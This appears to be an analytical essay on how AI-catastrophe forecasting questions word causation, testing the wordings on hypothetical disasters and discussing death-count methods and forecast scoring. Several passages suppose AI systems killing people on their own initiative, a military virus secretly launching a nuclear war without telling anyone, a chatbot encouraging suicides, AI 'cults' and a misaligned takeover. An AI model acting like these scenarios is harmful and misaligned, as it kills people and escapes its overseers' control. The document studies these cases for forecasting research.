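People who create questions on Manifold write their own criteria and often resolve the questions using their own judgement, so Manifold's questions vary more. Two of them use "directly" to mean almost opposite things.

A question about a massive catastrophe before 2030 requires at least a million deaths, or $100 billion in damage, "directly attributable to AI". A disaster counts if people use AI's capabilities to cause it, including through misuse or in a conflict, so the pathogen case would qualify if enough people died. "Directly" therefore seems to mean only that AI's connection to the disaster must be clear.

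Another question, about $1 billion in damage, requires that "AI actions are directly causing" the incident. Its creator values each death at $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough to reach the threshold. The AI must take part in the decisions that lead to the disaster, and helping a person develop a weapon isn't enough. So a pathogen that would resolve the million-death question yes might not count for this question, which has a far lower threshold.

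The dollar thresholds introduce another kind of cause, which is investors' reactions to AI. Technology companies lost about $1 trillion in market value when DeepSeek's AI model went viral. The losses wouldn't have happened without AI, but nobody would call them the kind of catastrophe the questions are about. The creator of the $1 billion question excludes share price falls caused by damage to a company's reputation. The million-death question has no explicit exclusion, so a very literal resolver could count a market crash in which nobody was hurt.

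Fault also matters in a Manifold series on disasters before 2029, which counts only those in which the AI acts maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement. Deaths don't count if the AI was following the orders of an authorised human. The creator thus judges the AI by a standard that a court would apply to a person. The answer could also depend on how attackers obtained the model, because those who downloaded a freely available model were arguably authorised, while those who stole one weren't. If the model was stolen, a resolver might say that it showed poor judgement in helping them.

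Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, used "primary cause" in a Manifold question and explained it in terms of legal or moral fault. Fault gives the resolver a common scale for comparing a person's part with AI's, which "primary cause" alone does not. But an AI system can't be at fault in law, so the resolver would have to look for legal fault in its developer or user, or blame a program morally. Fault also needn't be proportional to contribution, since a model could do 90% of the design work on a pathogen while all the fault lay with the group that used it.

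Some questions say only that AI "causes" the deaths, without defining what that means. The headline of Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* adds only that the deaths must fall within less than three months. In the comments, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was most likely to happen if somebody used an AI short of superintelligence to build a pandemic, but asked, "Would that even count?"

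### The wordings compared

The last column shows whether the wording comes from a complete text, a headline, a quotation or a summary.

| Question | Causal words | Test or tests | Time limit | Human acts | Form of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, extinction | "direct or proximate cause"; "but for" AI's "substantial involvement" | All three | AI's part within one year before the event; deadlines in 2030, 2050 and 2100 | No explicit rule; may matter under "proximate" | FRI's restatement |
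| XPT, catastrophe | Risk "from AI" | Probably as for extinction | Deaths within five years | Probably as for extinction | FRI's summary |
| FRI's ultimate question | "a proximate cause" | Proximate cause, as shorthand for the XPT definition | Before 2100 | Depends on the meaning of "proximate" | FRI's summary |
| Metaculus, population below 5,000 | "but for" AI's "substantial involvement" | But-for and substantial contribution | AI's part within one year before the event; before 2100 | No explicit rule in the quoted words | Headline, and quotation from fine print |
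| FRI, AI-related deaths | "cause the deaths" | Undefined | Incidents within one year; by 2050 | Excludes deaths that the people in control intended | Complete |
| Metaculus, a million deaths | "kills" | Undefined | Before 2050 | No rule in the headline | Headline |
| FRI, 100 deaths | "the cause" | Undefined | Deaths within one year; before 2050 | Excludes incidents due entirely to human error or malice | Complete |
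| FRI, biological warfare | "played a major role" | Substantial contribution | By 2070 | Requires a state to use the weapon | Complete |
| FRI, Repeated AI harms | "would not have occurred" | But-for | First event by 2045 | No rule about intention | Complete |
| Metaculus, Ragnarök | "resulting principally from the deployment" | Principal cause, perhaps also but-for | Population falls within five years; before 2100 | Resolver weighs them against AI | Headline, and quotation from fine print |
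| Metaculus, 7814 | "precipitated by AI malfunction" | Trigger | Before 2032 | Excludes orders to cause a disaster, and negligence | Headline, and summary of fine print |
| Manifold, massive catastrophe | "directly attributable to AI" | Attribution | Before 2030 | Includes misuse and conflict | Quotation and summary |
| Manifold, $1 billion in damage | "directly causing" | Direct cause | Creator's deadline | Excludes mere help to a human | Quotation and summary |
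| Manifold, 5% of humans | "causes death" | Undefined | Deaths within three months; before 2030 | No rule in the headline | Headline |

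## Which deaths count under each wording

The Metaculus page for lbiii's question about AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people lists, among similar questions, the one that begins "If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people" and the Ragnarök question about an AI "failure-mode". Each of the three has a different causal clause, which someone forecasting on them quickly could miss.

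One way to find out how much the clauses differ is to apply them to the same disasters. The four wordings compared here are FRI's combined formula from the XPT, "principally from the deployment" of AI systems, "precipitated by AI malfunction" (with its rules against human orders and negligence), and a bare "caused by AI". Ignore the number of deaths for now. The cases are:

1. Rogue attack: an AI system that a company has put into service starts killing people on its own initiative. Investigators find that its developers and operators took reasonable care.
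2. Pathogen: a group designs a pathogen with a model's help and releases it a few months later. The group could not have designed it without AI.
3. False alarm: an AI early-warning system reports missiles that don't exist. A general has time to check satellite images but doesn't, and orders a counterattack that would not have happened without the report.
4. Ordered war: an army's autonomous weapons kill the people it wanted to kill, in a war that would have happened anyway. With ordinary weapons the army would have killed about as many.
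5. Scattered deaths: self-driving cars, hospital triage programs and drug-dosing systems from many companies make thousands of fatal errors, each killing one person.
6. Suicides: several hundred people who were already depressed kill themselves after months of conversations with one company's chatbot, which encouraged some of them.
7. Famine: AI trading systems set off a banking collapse. The country can no longer pay for food imports, and a famine follows two years later.

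In the table, "disputed" means that two careful resolvers could agree on all of these facts and still give different answers.

| Case | FRI's formula | "Principally from the deployment" | "Precipitated by AI malfunction" | "Caused by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pathogen | Yes | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| False alarm | Yes | Disputed | Disputed | Yes |
| Ordered war | No | Disputed | No | Disputed |
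| Scattered deaths | Disputed | Disputed | No | Disputed |
| Suicides | Disputed | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Famine | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed |

The FRI column is based on reading the but-for sentence as an explanation of "direct or proximate cause", which is probably the best of the three readings in the previous section. Under the other two, a resolver could also dispute the verdict on the pathogen, or the verdict on the ordered war because the weapons killed people directly.

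The rogue attack is the only case that resolves the same way under all four wordings, and this depends on the finding of reasonable care. If an engineer had ignored a warning about the system, the malfunction question might resolve no while the others still resolved yes.

### Deaths that people intended

People wanted the deaths in both the pathogen case and the ordered war, but FRI's formula counts only the pathogen deaths, because the group needed AI and the army didn't. If the group could easily have worked from textbooks, and the army had no other way of reaching its victims, the formula would count only the war deaths. The malfunction question excludes both cases because people gave the orders and the AI did what they wanted.

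Under "principally", the deaths from this epidemic probably don't count as AI-caused, though counting them would be defensible. The resolver has to weigh the model's design work against the group's decision to kill. If the group consisted of amateurs who contributed little beyond the intent to kill, a resolver could reasonably call AI the principal cause. But the headline refers to an AI "failure-mode", and nothing failed. The Ragnarök series also has a question about biological catastrophes, which seems to fit this epidemic better.

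The ordered war clearly involves a deployment of AI systems, but it fits "principally" less well. One resolver could say that the weapons did nearly all the killing, while another could say that the decision to fight mattered more, especially since the army had other weapons that would have killed about as many people.

With a bare causal clause, the answer may depend on the verb. "AI caused the deaths" fits the pathogen case better than "AI killed them", because the model's work led to the epidemic but the model didn't infect anyone. "Killed" fits the ordered war better. A drone that selects a target and fires at it has killed somebody in a fairly literal sense, but it's doubtful whether AI caused the death toll if the toll would have been the same without it. A question writer who swaps one verb for the other to shorten a headline can therefore change both answers.

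### A war that starts with a false report

Deaths from the false alarm clearly count under FRI's formula, because the counterattack would not have happened without the report and came shortly after it. Even a resolver who required proximate cause should usually count them, since the general was careless and the system supplied the reason for the attack. They also count under "caused by AI", for much the same reasons.

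"Principally" is harder to apply because both the report and the general's decision were necessary. One way to compare them is to ask what other generals would have done. The report looks like the main cause if nearly all of them would have launched, but the general's failure to check the images looks like the main cause if nearly all of them would have checked. The facts of the case don't settle this, and the question's text contains no instruction to make the comparison.

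Under the malfunction wording, the verdict depends on how strictly the resolver applies the negligence rule to the general's failure to check the images.

The same war raises a different problem for FRI's "AI-related deaths" question. McCaslin and colleagues print the expert suggestion behind the question, which gives "war caused by AI systems" as an example. But the finished question counts only deaths that, according to a panel, the people in control of the AI didn't intend. The general intended to kill people on the other side, so the question excludes the war if the panel decides that the general controlled the early-warning system, even though the war seems to match the expert's example. The war counts if the panel decides that the system's engineers controlled it, because they didn't want anyone to die.

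FRI's question about nuclear weapons could avoid this problem if the counterattack was nuclear, because it relies on an official's statement about the cause rather than on what the general intended.

### Adding up separate deaths

In the scattered deaths, the link between AI and each death is often strong. If a dosing system gives a patient ten times the right amount of a drug, the patient may well die of an overdose that would not have happened without AI. Triage errors are less clear. Suppose a program sends home a man having a heart attack who would have had a 40% chance of dying even in hospital. His death was not "extremely unlikely" without AI, and a resolver could also say that the heart attack was its principal cause. Under both FRI's formula and "principally", some of the scattered deaths would therefore count and others might not.

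The resolver also has to decide whether the deaths belong together. The malfunction question is about "an event", and thousands of unrelated errors by unrelated products aren't one event, so the verdict is no even though many of the deaths involved a malfunction. FRI's formula mentions both "the deaths" and "events", so a resolver could treat every death as an event or look for a single disaster that includes them all. The Ragnarök wording is more helpful because "system(s)" allows for several AI systems, but it still refers to a catastrophe.

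The questions in the appendix to McCaslin and colleagues' report add up deaths in different ways. The table compares them using a hypothetical year before 2040 in which 3,000 people die. Self-driving cars from four companies kill 400 people each, triage programs from twenty companies kill 50 each, and a single fault in one company's dosing system kills 400. The table applies the questions' death thresholds and ignores their other conditions.

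| FRI question | Deaths that it adds together | Largest total here | Threshold | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental damage | All unintended deaths from privately developed and deployed AI by 2040 | 3,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Repeated AI harms | Deaths that one company causes | 400 | 1,000 | No |
| Warning shots | Deaths in one event or a related series | At least 400 | 200 | Yes |
| 100 deaths | Deaths that "an AI system" causes within one year | 400 | 100 | Yes |

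The total for "Warning shots" is at least 400 because the dosing deaths share a fault and are presumably related. If all crashes involving self-driving cars also count as related, the total rises to 1,600. If any two AI errors count as related, the total is 3,000, but then the word "related" doesn't exclude any deaths.

Whether deaths reach a question's threshold also depends on the period over which the question adds them up. An AI product that kills 90 people a year would never reach 100 deaths within one year. After twelve years it would have killed 1,080, enough for the accidental-damage question if all twelve years fell before the deadline.

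### Lives that AI saved

Suppose that human drivers would have killed 4,000 people on the journeys in which self-driving cars killed 1,600. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,600 would have died under human drivers too. There are then three ways to count the deaths that AI caused:

- A gross count includes everyone the cars killed, which is 1,600.
- The but-for test, applied to each death, removes the 100 who would have died anyway and leaves 1,500.
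- A net count compares the two totals. It gives 1,600 − 4,000, or −2,400, because the cars saved 3,900 people and killed 1,500 who would otherwise have lived.

All three counts are correct. The gross and but-for counts measure how many people AI killed, while the net count measures whether AI made the roads more dangerous. AI caused deaths even though it saved 3,900 other people.

The bare wording probably favours a gross count, since people counting road deaths don't usually subtract the passengers who reached hospital in time. FRI's formula could support a count of 1,500, because each of those deaths would not have happened without AI. It could also support a count of zero if "the event" is the year's total on these roads, because at least 1,600 deaths would have occurred without AI.

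Ragnarök, intentionally or not, uses a net count of deaths minus lives saved, because it defines a catastrophe by a fall in population, which includes people AI keeps alive. Two worlds with the same number of AI-caused deaths could therefore get different answers if AI medicine was better in one of them.

Net counting also requires a rule for which AI systems to count together. The dosing system killed 400 people. If nurses doing the same work would have killed 150, its net count is 250, but counting it together with the cars gives a total of −2,150. If the count also included AI-designed drugs, a rogue AI system could murder a million people in a year when those drugs saved two million, and the net count would be below zero. A question about whether AI will kill a million people would then resolve no, which nobody asking it would want.

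A question writer who wants a net count could limit it to one system doing one job. For most questions about disasters, though, it would be simpler to count everyone AI killed and state that lives saved elsewhere don't reduce the count.

### Suicides and chatbots

Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI in 2024, after her 14-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, killed himself. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death. A resolver waiting for a court to rule on causation would have learned very little from the case.

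The suicides are a difficult case for FRI's formula because the people who died were already depressed. Some would have died anyway, and it may be impossible to say which. Suppose a million depressed people use the chatbot, 500 of them kill themselves within a year, and 300 would have done so without it. (These numbers are invented.) If the chatbot prevented no suicides, it was necessary for 200 of the 500 deaths, so there is a 40% chance that it was necessary for any particular one. A resolver who asks of each death whether the chatbot was probably necessary would count none, while one who looks at the whole group would count 200.

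With the same totals, evidence that the chatbot also saved lives makes it look more likely to have caused each death. If it talked 100 people out of suicide, only 200 of the 500 would have died without it, and it was necessary for the other 300 deaths. The chance that it was necessary for each death rises to 60%, so the resolver who looks at people one by one now counts all 500. Even 60% is far from showing that a death would have been "extremely unlikely" without AI, which is why the cell stays disputed.

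These deaths don't count under the "principally" wording because the people were ill before the conversations began, and for most of them the illness would outweigh the chatbot as a cause. The death of someone who had been well could count.

The malfunction wording fits the earliest deaths better than the later ones. The company presumably didn't intend its chatbot to encourage suicide, so the behaviour may have been unexpected at first. After several deaths and a lawsuit, it was no longer unexpected, and a company that failed to fix it would look negligent. The resolver would also have to decide whether hundreds of deaths over many months count as one event because they involve one product.

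A bare causal clause leaves the resolver to decide how much weight to give the person's own decision. A resolver who thinks a free choice breaks the causal chain will answer no, but it's questionable how free the choice was if the person was severely ill and a chatbot had been encouraging it for months.

### A famine two years later

FRI's formula requires AI's involvement within one year before "the event". If the event is the famine, AI's involvement came two years earlier and the deaths don't count. If the event is the banking collapse, AI was involved within the year and the famine is one of the consequences, so the deaths count. Counting back from the first infection makes sense for an epidemic because that infection is part of the epidemic, but a banking collapse is not part of the famine that follows it.

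The Ragnarök wording has no such limit on when the deployment happened, but two years leave time for other causes to contribute. The government might have refused foreign aid, other countries might have banned food exports, or the harvest might have failed. Each of these makes it harder to call the trading systems the principal cause. They matter less under a bare "caused by AI", because AI doesn't have to outweigh the other causes, but a resolver could still decide that AI was too remote a cause.

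It is also unclear whether anything malfunctioned. The market behaved unexpectedly, but each AI trading system might have done what its designers intended, which was to sell when prices fell. The collapse might have come from thousands of them selling at once.

Restoring the thresholds changes this case the most. The malfunction question also counts $1 billion in damage, so if the resolver finds a malfunction, the collapse could resolve that question yes before anyone has starved. The population questions depend on deaths from the famine, and a question that closes a year after the collapse would end too early to count them.

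Deaths from economic crises are hard to count. Seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chances that various catastrophes would cause more than a million "direct deaths" in one of the next ten years. One of them found indirect deaths from economic events very difficult to measure. The Great Depression might have raised life expectancy in the United States, while the Soviet collapse led to an estimated three million excess deaths in Russia over ten years. If spread evenly, those deaths would average 300,000 a year, well below a threshold of a million in one year. Another member argued that hyperinflation alone doesn't kill people, but that a government defaulting on its debts could have much worse effects.

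The word "direct" might exclude all deaths from famine, although Samotsvety doesn't seem to have treated it as a strict rule. In its section on volcanoes, the group notes that death tolls usually cover only immediate deaths in the region, and that we may also care about deaths from famine.

### What forecasters took to be included

FRI published extracts from the XPT teams' written arguments, in which participants considered much more than rogue AI. One team listed the use of AI in areas that are already dangerous, such as war, nuclear material and pathogens, and in critical systems such as energy, food supply and finance. So at least some participants were considering disasters rather like the famine.

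The AI-released pathogens and the nuclear wars mentioned in the previous section come from the same extracts. An AI releasing a pathogen resembles the pathogen case, except that the AI releases it instead of the group.

Even a writer who argued for a low forecast raised the possibility of a false alarm. The writer saw no reason to give AI control of nuclear weapons, and thought the danger of doing so would be misread sensor data, not the AI's motives.

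One team's story doesn't fit neatly into any of the seven cases. A military programme builds a computer virus and, as a test, instructs it to take over control systems and start a nuclear war against a hostile country. The virus passes the test, then decides to prove itself in a real situation without telling anyone. Humans built it for this purpose and gave it a similar instruction, but nobody ordered the actual attack. The malfunction question would probably count the surprise launch if the resolver overlooked the lax safety rules that the story also mentions.

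These extracts are weak evidence about the forecasts because they show that somebody on a team raised a scenario, not that the team agreed it would count or that it contributed much to anyone's probability estimate. Some of the arguments for low forecasts suggest a narrower reading. One team wrote that a human would always be "kept in the loop" as a safeguard. Keeping a human in the loop makes some disasters less likely, but a war can still count under FRI's formula, as the false alarm shows. A participant who assumed that human control ruled out an AI-caused catastrophe was forecasting a smaller set of disasters than the formula covers.

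McCaslin and colleagues drew questions about concrete harms from 10 of their 21 expert interviews and all three of their interviews with superforecasters. These questions also covered a broad range of disasters, including AI combined with biological or nuclear weapons, AI systems that manipulate people, and smaller accidents. One expert suggested watching for AI "cults", in which an AI directs tens of thousands of people. If such followers released a pathogen, the deaths would be deliberate, but the AI would have supplied the motive as well as the design, so the case would look much more like a rogue attack.

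Samotsvety counted a disaster with several causes in every category it fitted. In the group's example, a biological weapon that AI invents and someone uses during a third world war counts under AI, biological weapons and the world war. The pathogen case would therefore seem to count under AI, although people released it.

Under Samotsvety's rule, a disaster can belong to more than one category, but the rule doesn't specify how much AI must contribute before a war belongs under AI. One forecaster thought war was fairly likely "due in large part" to superintelligent AI, but was "not sure whether AI-caused wars count" in the AI category. Another gave a 70% chance of a million deaths from AI if superintelligence arrived within the decade, explicitly assuming that "AI-powered wars" counted alongside misuse and takeover. The two may have meant different wars, since an AI-powered war could be one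 that people start and fight with AI, like the ordered war, while an AI-caused war could be one that AI brings about and people fight with ordinary weapons.

The opposite problem arose in the war category, where one forecaster remarked that a takeover by misaligned AI might be hard to classify. All four causal wordings would count such a takeover as caused by AI if it resembled the rogue attack, but they don't determine whether it is also a war.

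## What a resolver must know to apply each test

The previous section supplied the facts for its seven cases. The pathogen counted under FRI's formula, for example, because the description specified that the group could not have designed it without AI. A real resolver would have to establish such facts, and the evidence needed depends on the test.

### The evidence for each test

To apply the but-for test in the pathogen case, investigators could interview members of the group, look for earlier failed attempts, and ask biologists how hard the work is. They could also look at experiments such as one from 2025, in which a nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly chose which of them could use language models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams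 and colleagues, reports that 5.2% of the novices with language models and the internet completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial is about as strong as evidence on what AI adds can get, but it wouldn't settle the pathogen case because it measured the average effect of mid-2025 models on novices. The resolver has to judge one group that succeeded, which is unlikely to be average and may have had a trained biologist and a newer model.

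Asking a panel of experts may not help much either. Before the results came out, 17 virologists predicted how the novices would do. Their median forecast for the novices without language models was 30%, more than four times the true figure, while the median among 30 superforecasters was about 8%. The samples were small and the differences between forecaster groups weren't statistically significant, but a panel would probably consult virologists about what the group could have done alone.

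Evidence of substantial contribution is easier to find because it concerns what actually happened. Investigators can read the group's chat logs and laboratory notebooks, although the chat logs may not exist if the group ran a downloaded model on its own computers. Even a complete record wouldn't show how large a contribution has to be to count as substantial.

For proximate cause, the resolver needs to know what somebody could have foreseen, or whether somebody was at fault. The best evidence might be a company's internal safety tests and the warnings its staff ignored. Courts, unlike forecasting platforms, can force a company to hand these over, but they are slow. In Laura Doull's case, ten years passed between the missed diagnosis and the ruling by the state's highest court. Many cases settle, as Megan Garcia's did, so no court makes a finding. If a question about deaths before 2050 depends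 on a court's view of causation, it could easily stay open until 2060.

### Counting the dead after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017. Published estimates of the death toll range from 64 to more than 5,000, mostly because researchers and officials used different methods to link deaths to the storm.

Puerto Rico's official count of deaths from Hurricane Maria stood at 64 in early December 2017. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, explain that the Institute of Forensic Sciences had to confirm every disaster-related death, so either the body had to be brought to San Juan or a medical examiner had to travel to it. The definition was fairly broad. Under federal guidelines, a death could count if flying debris caused it or if unsafe conditions led to a loss of necessary medical care. The death of a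 patient whose breathing machine stopped during a power cut could therefore have counted.

Many such deaths never reached the official list. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* reports interviews with 26 people involved in certifying and registering deaths. Guidelines circulated after the storm recommended that doctors record other conditions that had contributed to a death. This confused some interviewees, and others didn't want to link deaths to the hurricane because the judgement was subjective and they worried about liability. In practice, the official count was therefore closer to a count of deaths caused directly by the hurricane, although on paper it resembles a contribution test that doctors and examiners apply to one death at a time.

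The university's own estimate, which the governor had commissioned, works like a but-for test on the whole population. Registrars recorded 16,608 deaths from September 2017 through February 2018. The researchers used records from the previous seven years to predict how many people would have died without the hurricane, allowing for age, sex, season and the wealth of each municipality. The prediction was 13,633, which leaves 2,975 excess deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 2,658 to 3,290. The method doesn't identify which of the 16,608 people would have lived without the hurricane. Governor Ricardo Rosselló adopted 2,975 as the official toll in August 2018, according to Axios' *Hurricane Maria's official death count raised to 2,975 after study* (2018).

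The estimate of excess deaths also depends on what researchers assume would have happened without the hurricane. About 8% of the population left the island during those months. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) gives one estimate that accounts for this (2,975) and one that assumes the population followed its earlier trend (1,191, with an interval of 836 to 1,544). Both use the same actual deaths. Their intervals don't overlap because each covers only the statistical uncertainty within its own scenario.

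The larger estimate is probably better, since the prediction shouldn't include people who had moved to Florida and could no longer die in Puerto Rico. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued for about 1,100 deaths and complained that the university had publicised only the scenario with the larger number.

Kishore and colleagues based their post-hurricane count on a household survey instead of death certificates. In early 2018 they surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households, with 9,522 members, and asked who had died. The death rate from September 20 through December 31 was 62% higher than the official rate for the same period in 2016, which implies 4,645 excess deaths, with a 95% interval of 793 to 8,498.

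The interval is wide because deaths are rare. The survey found only 56 deaths in the whole year, 38 of them after the hurricane (Harvard FXB Center, 2018). At the 2016 rate there would have been about 23 in that period, so the estimate for the entire island depends on roughly 15 extra deaths in the sample. The survey also missed people who lived alone and died, because nobody was left in the household to report the death. A simple adjustment for this and for household size raises the estimate to 5,740.

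This is also a but-for count, using a single earlier year to estimate deaths without the hurricane. The same survey provides an attribution count, because the researchers asked relatives why each person had died. Relatives blamed delayed or prevented medical care for about a third of the 38 deaths and the hurricane itself for nearly one in ten. That makes about 16 deaths, close to the 15 from the but-for method. With numbers this small, the agreement could be chance, and the researchers couldn't verify the relatives' accounts.

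| Count | Deaths (95% interval) | Period | Closest causal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified deaths | 64 | To early December 2017 | Contribution on paper, direct cause in practice |
| George Washington University, allowing for people who left | 2,975 (2,658–3,290) | September 2017 to February 2018 | But-for, across the population |
| The same study, ignoring the exodus | 1,191 (836–1,544) | September 2017 to February 2018 | But-for, across the population |
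| Harvard survey | 4,645 (793–8,498) | September 20 to December 31, 2017 | But-for, across the population |
| Harvard survey, adjusted | 5,740 (1,506–9,889) | September 20 to December 31, 2017 | But-for, across the population |

The two main excess-death estimates conflict less than they seem to. The George Washington figure for September to December alone is 2,098, well inside Harvard's interval.

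Suppose a forecasting question had asked whether Maria would kill at least 1,000 people. A resolver who used the official toll would have answered no at the end of 2017 and yes a year later, even though no one else had died. The unadjusted Harvard survey's best estimate was far above 1,000, but its interval started below that number. Question writers can avoid these problems by specifying the source, the date on which the resolver will consult it, and whether the best estimate is enough.

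Excess deaths would be harder to use for AI than for a hurricane. A hurricane arrives on a known day, so deaths in earlier years show roughly how many people would have died without it. For an epidemic that a group started with AI's help, the same method would give the epidemic's death toll, but the resolver would still have to decide whether the epidemic would have happened without AI. If chatbots or medical software spread gradually to everyone, there may be no recent period or similar population without them to compare with.

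### Letting officials and journalists decide

Instead of relying on an expert panel, as some of FRI's questions do, a question writer can count only deaths that an official body or a newspaper attributes to AI. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* does this. To resolve yes, it needs an official report from a body such as a government, regulator or court, or an article in which a major news organisation "credibly reports such a finding". The source must state that:

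- at least 1,000 people died in one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents
- the use or misuse of a deployed AI system was "a primary cause" of the deaths
- the primary cause wasn't solely human error or the failure of equipment other than AI

The resolver's job is then mostly to search for a document. The resolver must also judge whether AI was "directly involved in the operational chain of events", and the market's creator or Manifold's moderators decide borderline cases on the balance of evidence. For example, the creator has confirmed that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would count if they added up to 1,000 over the years, even if the cars were safer than human drivers. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the criterion of "one incident or a clearly linked chain".

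With wording like this, the answer depends on reporting as well as deaths. For illustration, suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI will be a primary cause of 1,000 deaths in one incident, and a 60% chance that a qualifying source would report it in time. If no such disaster happens, there is a 2% chance that a source will wrongly blame AI for a different one. She should forecast 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 7.8%. Nearly a quarter of that comes from mistaken reports. It also leaves out four of the ten percentage points that most readers would care about, because those are cases where AI caused the deaths but no qualifying source reported it in time.

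In December 2017 the official count of deaths from Hurricane Maria was 64, while the New York Times published an estimate of 1,052. A question that accepted either kind of source would have had two answers in the same week. Manifold's phrase "such a finding" doesn't settle which source counts, because it could mean a newspaper's own analysis or only its report of an official finding.

Officials may have a motive to keep quiet, as with FRI's question on nuclear weapons, and they often control the data. Puerto Rico's government stopped sharing mortality data with the public that December and refused the Harvard researchers' request for it. Some community leaders told the George Washington team that they thought the government was withholding information to avoid blame.

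A resolver also needs to know which causal test a source used, but the source may never state it. An accident investigator who calls AI "a primary cause" may have used a but-for test, while a journalist who writes the same phrase may only be repeating what a lawyer told her.

### Forecasts with and without a capability

FRI took another approach in 2025, in a study of whether large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) could make biological attacks more likely. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. They asked for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how it would change under 13 scenarios about what LLMs could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives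 these medians for the experts:

| Condition | Risk of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies block attempts to get round their safeguards and the law requires DNA and RNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

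A resolver would have to establish only that humans caused the epidemic, by accident or on purpose, and how many people it killed, not whether AI caused it. The forecasts still reflect AI's expected effect, because the median risk is five times as high with the virology capability as at baseline. For someone choosing a policy, that comparison is more useful than knowing how a resolver would assign blame afterwards.

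However, the gap between the two forecasts isn't necessarily AI's effect. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using face masks as an example. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more US COVID-19 deaths if the government requires masks than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to require masks when many people are dying. Similarly, a world in which AI matches top virologists early is probably one in which other technology has also advanced quickly, and part of the extra risk might come from that technology.

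They recommend asking forecasters to assume that the change happens immediately and everything else stays the same. They point out that an unconditional baseline includes some chance that the change happens anyway. FRI's 0.3% therefore isn't a forecast for a world without AI, or even for one without the virology capability. Their cleanest design would add a third forecast that assumes the change doesn't happen immediately.

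People also may not revise their forecasts the way these answers suggest. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but FRI and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. If the experts had meant their conditional answers literally, their forecasts should have moved towards 1.5%. When Parry and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters later that year, using a slightly broader definition of the outbreak, the median was still 0.3%. This is only weak evidence of inconsistency, because the sample was different and some of the forecasters may not have known about o3.

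In the follow-up survey, Parry and colleagues made the comparison more precise by asking forecasters to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. Their median risk estimate rose to 0.7%. Because the imagined trial assigned LLMs at random, the difference in laboratory success would be an effect of the LLMs. The link from laboratory success to an outbreak still rests on the forecasters' judgement.

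### Scoring questions that nobody can resolve yet

Paired forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two worlds will exist. Questions about 2100 are hard to score for a simpler reason. Many of the forecasters will be dead by then, and so will nearly everyone else if the answer to an extinction question is yes. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose supplementing accuracy scores with measures of how well forecasters predict each other's judgements. The XPT used one of these measures, reciprocal scoring, for its long-range questions.

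In the version that Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose, organisers divide forecasters into two teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the others to look for the truth, the best strategy is to look for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they want to match each other but can't coordinate.

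An experiment supports reciprocal scoring. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. But the experiment used outcomes that could be established objectively, so it doesn't show what happens when forecasters disagree about what the question means.

Karger and colleagues give a small example of what could go wrong. Anna, Bob and Charlie each forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, since nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one forecaster always works hard, and everyone believes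 that hard work leads to the same number, only 500 million remains an equilibrium.

An ambiguous causal clause undermines that last assumption. In the first section's invented example, two people who agree about the future should say 4% under a but-for clause and 1% under a clause in which a deliberate attack breaks the causal chain. If the text allows both readings, all three forecasters could work hard and settle on either figure. The prize rewards whichever reading they expect the others to adopt, even if a lawyer or a careful resolver would choose the other one.

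A forecaster who isn't sure how the others read the clause may do best with a number that is wrong on both readings. Suppose she thinks there's a 70% chance that the other team's median will be 4% and a 30% chance that it will be 1%. Her best answer is the probability-weighted average, 3.1%, if her prize falls in proportion to the square of her error, but 4% if only near-exact matches pay well.

Karger and colleagues consider a related problem, in which a forecaster has a reason to ignore useful information because the other team might miss it. They propose large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the information, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%.

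The same thing can happen with fine print. A participant may notice a detail that others may have missed, that the XPT definition covers only AI's involvement in the year before the event. But the target is the other team's median, so unless someone on that team persuades about half of it to apply the one-year limit, the participant will earn more by forecasting as if the limit weren't there.

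## How far forecasts move when the causal wording changes

A coherent forecaster assigns a probability to each kind of disaster and answers a question by adding up the probabilities of the kinds that the question's wording counts. When the wording changes, how far the answer should move depends on which disasters the forecaster expects.

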